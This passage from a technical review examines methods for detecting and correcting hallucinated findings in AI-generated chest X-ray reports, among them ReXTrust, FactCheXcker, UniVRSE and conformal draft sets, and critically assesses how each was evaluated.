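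On claims that GPT-4o rated as clinically significant, ReXTrust's AUROC was 0.896, but it was weak on some of the most serious ones. Its F1 was 0.91 for claims about pneumonia, 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes, even though this test counted only claims with very high or very low scores. In one example, it gave only a 0.08 probability of error to a false statement that the lungs showed no consolidation (air replaced by fluid or other material).

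Hardy and colleagues expect the design to work with other VLMs, but they tested only MedVersa, on X-rays from a single hospital.

### Checking findings against the X-ray

*Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports* (2023) describes itself as the first work to check generated radiology reports against the image. Its classifier was trained on real and fake sentences paired with X-rays. Judging whole sentences made that classifier sensitive to writing style, so Mahmood and colleagues' checker judges single findings. Given an X-ray and a finding such as "edema", it predicts whether the finding is correct and draws a box where the finding should be.

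To train the checker, the researchers made about 27 million false examples by altering findings from radiologists' reports. They reversed a finding ("no edema"), moved it to another place, or replaced it with one that the report doesn't mention. The table gives the checker's accuracy on four image sets and the share of altered findings in each.

| Image set | Accuracy | Share of altered findings |
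|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome (gold) | 92% | 85% |
| MS-CXR | 94% | 92% |
| ChestX-ray8 | 92% | 87% |
| VinDr-CXR | 90% | 73% |

If the test portions had the same mix, a checker that labeled every finding false would match the last column. The result on VinDr-CXR is therefore much better evidence than the one on MS-CXR. The altered findings may also be easier to detect than real errors, since a VLM's mistakes usually fit the X-ray better than random replacements.

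Mahmood and colleagues also used the checker to score drafts from seven report generators. Its error scores had a concordance of 0.997 with scores based on reference findings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Calculating concordance from the 28 averages in the paper, one per generator and image set, gives the same figure, so the result shows that the checker can estimate a generator's average error, but not that it grades each patient's report correctly. The checker doesn't assess severity or omissions.

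*FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang et al., 2024) checks the measurements in AI-drafted reports. On average, 78% of these measurements concern the breathing tube, usually the distance from its tip to the carina, where the windpipe divides. A language model turns the sentence containing the measurement into a query and writes a short program that calls image tools. One tool checks whether there is a tube, and another locates its tip and the carina. The software then corrects the distance, or deletes the statement if it finds no tube.

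Across 11 VLMs, the average error in the distance fell from 1.93 to 0.82 cm, a reduction of 58%. The paper reports a 135% improvement because it divides the reduction by the new error. The share of reported tubes that also appeared in the radiologists' reports rose from 49% to 65%. The tools' own average error is 0.94 cm, and using them raised one VLM's error from 0.65 to 1.04 cm. Measurement still suits external checking well, because a distance has one correct value and a specialized tool can estimate it without a language prior.

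*Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty* (2026) uses specialized models to search the image for both a finding and an altered version of that finding, which can expose a false match. *CheXPoT* (2026) checks and corrects VLM-written reports.

### UniVRSE: one question for each claim

UniVRSE extends VASE, which compares a model's answers on a clean and a noisy image, from short questions to reports. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, splits the draft report into claims and, for each one, writes a question whose expected answer is that claim. The VLM answers each question ten times with each version of the image, and the VASE formula turns these answers into an uncertainty score for the claim. The table gives the AUROC on two sets of chest X-rays.

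| VLM | CheXpert Plus: RadFlag | CheXpert Plus: semantic entropy | CheXpert Plus: UniVRSE | IU-Xray: RadFlag | IU-Xray: semantic entropy | IU-Xray: UniVRSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.565 | 0.568 | 0.590 | 0.561 | 0.578 | 0.631 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0.557 | 0.602 | 0.625 | 0.697 | 0.757 | 0.781 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 0.580 | 0.602 | 0.617 | 0.737 | 0.804 | 0.817 |

UniVRSE scored highest in all six cases, beating semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.05. But on CheXpert Plus it never exceeded 0.625, which is too low to be useful for checking a report. RadFlag also scored lower here than the 0.80 it reached on MedVersa's drafts, so its performance depends heavily on the VLM and the data.

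Like semantic entropy, the score measures only how much the VLM's answers to a question differ from each other, so it can miss an error in the draft. If the draft places an effusion on the left and the VLM answers "on the right" every time, the score is zero even though every answer contradicts the draft. RadFlag could miss this error too, because it counts a sentence as partly supported when another draft gives a different location for the same finding.

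The labels also leave out many claims. DeepSeek-V3 sorted the claims into matched, hallucinated and "extraneous", meaning that the reference doesn't mention them. Extraneous claims made up 21% to 51% of the total, and the reported error rates make sense only if the detection test excluded them. For example, 75% of all LLaVA-Med's claims on CheXpert Plus were hallucinated, compared with about 95% of those in the test. If a model invents a nodule that the radiologist had no reason to mention, the claim could easily count as extraneous, and the test would then not measure whether UniVRSE catches it.

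### Several drafts with a guarantee

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, return a set of drafts that probably contains an acceptable one. The software samples drafts one at a time, rejects any that look poor or repeat an earlier one, and stops when it is confident enough in the set. Labelled examples fix the three thresholds, with the guarantee:

P[P(the set contains an acceptable draft) ≥ 1 − ε] ≥ 1 − δ

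The inner probability is over new X-rays, and the outer one is over the choice of labelled examples. With ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible sets of labelled examples would give thresholds that work for at least 70% of new X-rays. A further step marks individual sentences that are likely to be correct even if the draft as a whole isn't.

In the X-ray test, a draft was acceptable if all 14 of its CheXbert labels matched the radiologist's report. The guarantee applies only to this definition, and CheXbert's labels were not positively associated with radiologists' judgments in the later study. Kontogeorgis and colleagues set the thresholds with a looser CheXbert criterion and checked the sets against their radiologists' grades. With a target of 70%, the sets contained an acceptable draft for 75% to 76% of X-rays, but they included an average of 9.6 to 9.9 of the ten available drafts.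 SCOPE-Gen, another conformal method, included 4.7 to 5.0 drafts on average but fell just short of the target, at 67% to 68%.

In one setting, Quach and colleagues' method returned all ten drafts for every X-ray, but only 77% of the X-rays had at least one acceptable draft, so no threshold could have reached 80%. A radiologist would also have to find the acceptable draft in the set, which may take longer than writing a report.

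A VLM could instead express doubt within a single draft, as radiologists do. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) uses phrases from real reports that contain words such as "may" or "cannot exclude" to train a VLM to list the regions of an X-ray that call for hedging. Such drafts are harder to grade because the software has to count "possible pneumonia" as a finding, no finding, or something in between. The 2026 audit found that this choice affected its results.

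### Omissions, and where the X-rays come from

RadFlag and the checker by Mahmood and colleagues do not detect findings that a draft leaves out, and FactCheXcker corrects a draft only if the draft already mentions a breathing tube. When Heiman and colleagues ran FactCheXcker's tools on every X-ray, they found more of the missed tubes, but precision fell sharply. Catching omissions requires searching the whole image for every important finding, and each additional search can add false alarms.

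RadFlag, ReXTrust and FactCheXcker were all tested on MIMIC-CXR, which contains X-rays from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Many medical VLMs were also trained on its training split. A hospital with different equipment, patients or reporting habits may get different results, and the tests did not cover CT or MRI reports. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review that covers several kinds of imaging, concludes that no single detection method works well in all clinical settings.

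None of the studies of RadFlag, ReXTrust, FactCheXcker, UniVRSE or Mahmood and colleagues' checker had radiologists use the flags while reading X-rays. A trial that did this would need to measure missed findings as well as corrected errors, because a radiologist who sees no flags on a draft report may check the X-ray less carefully.
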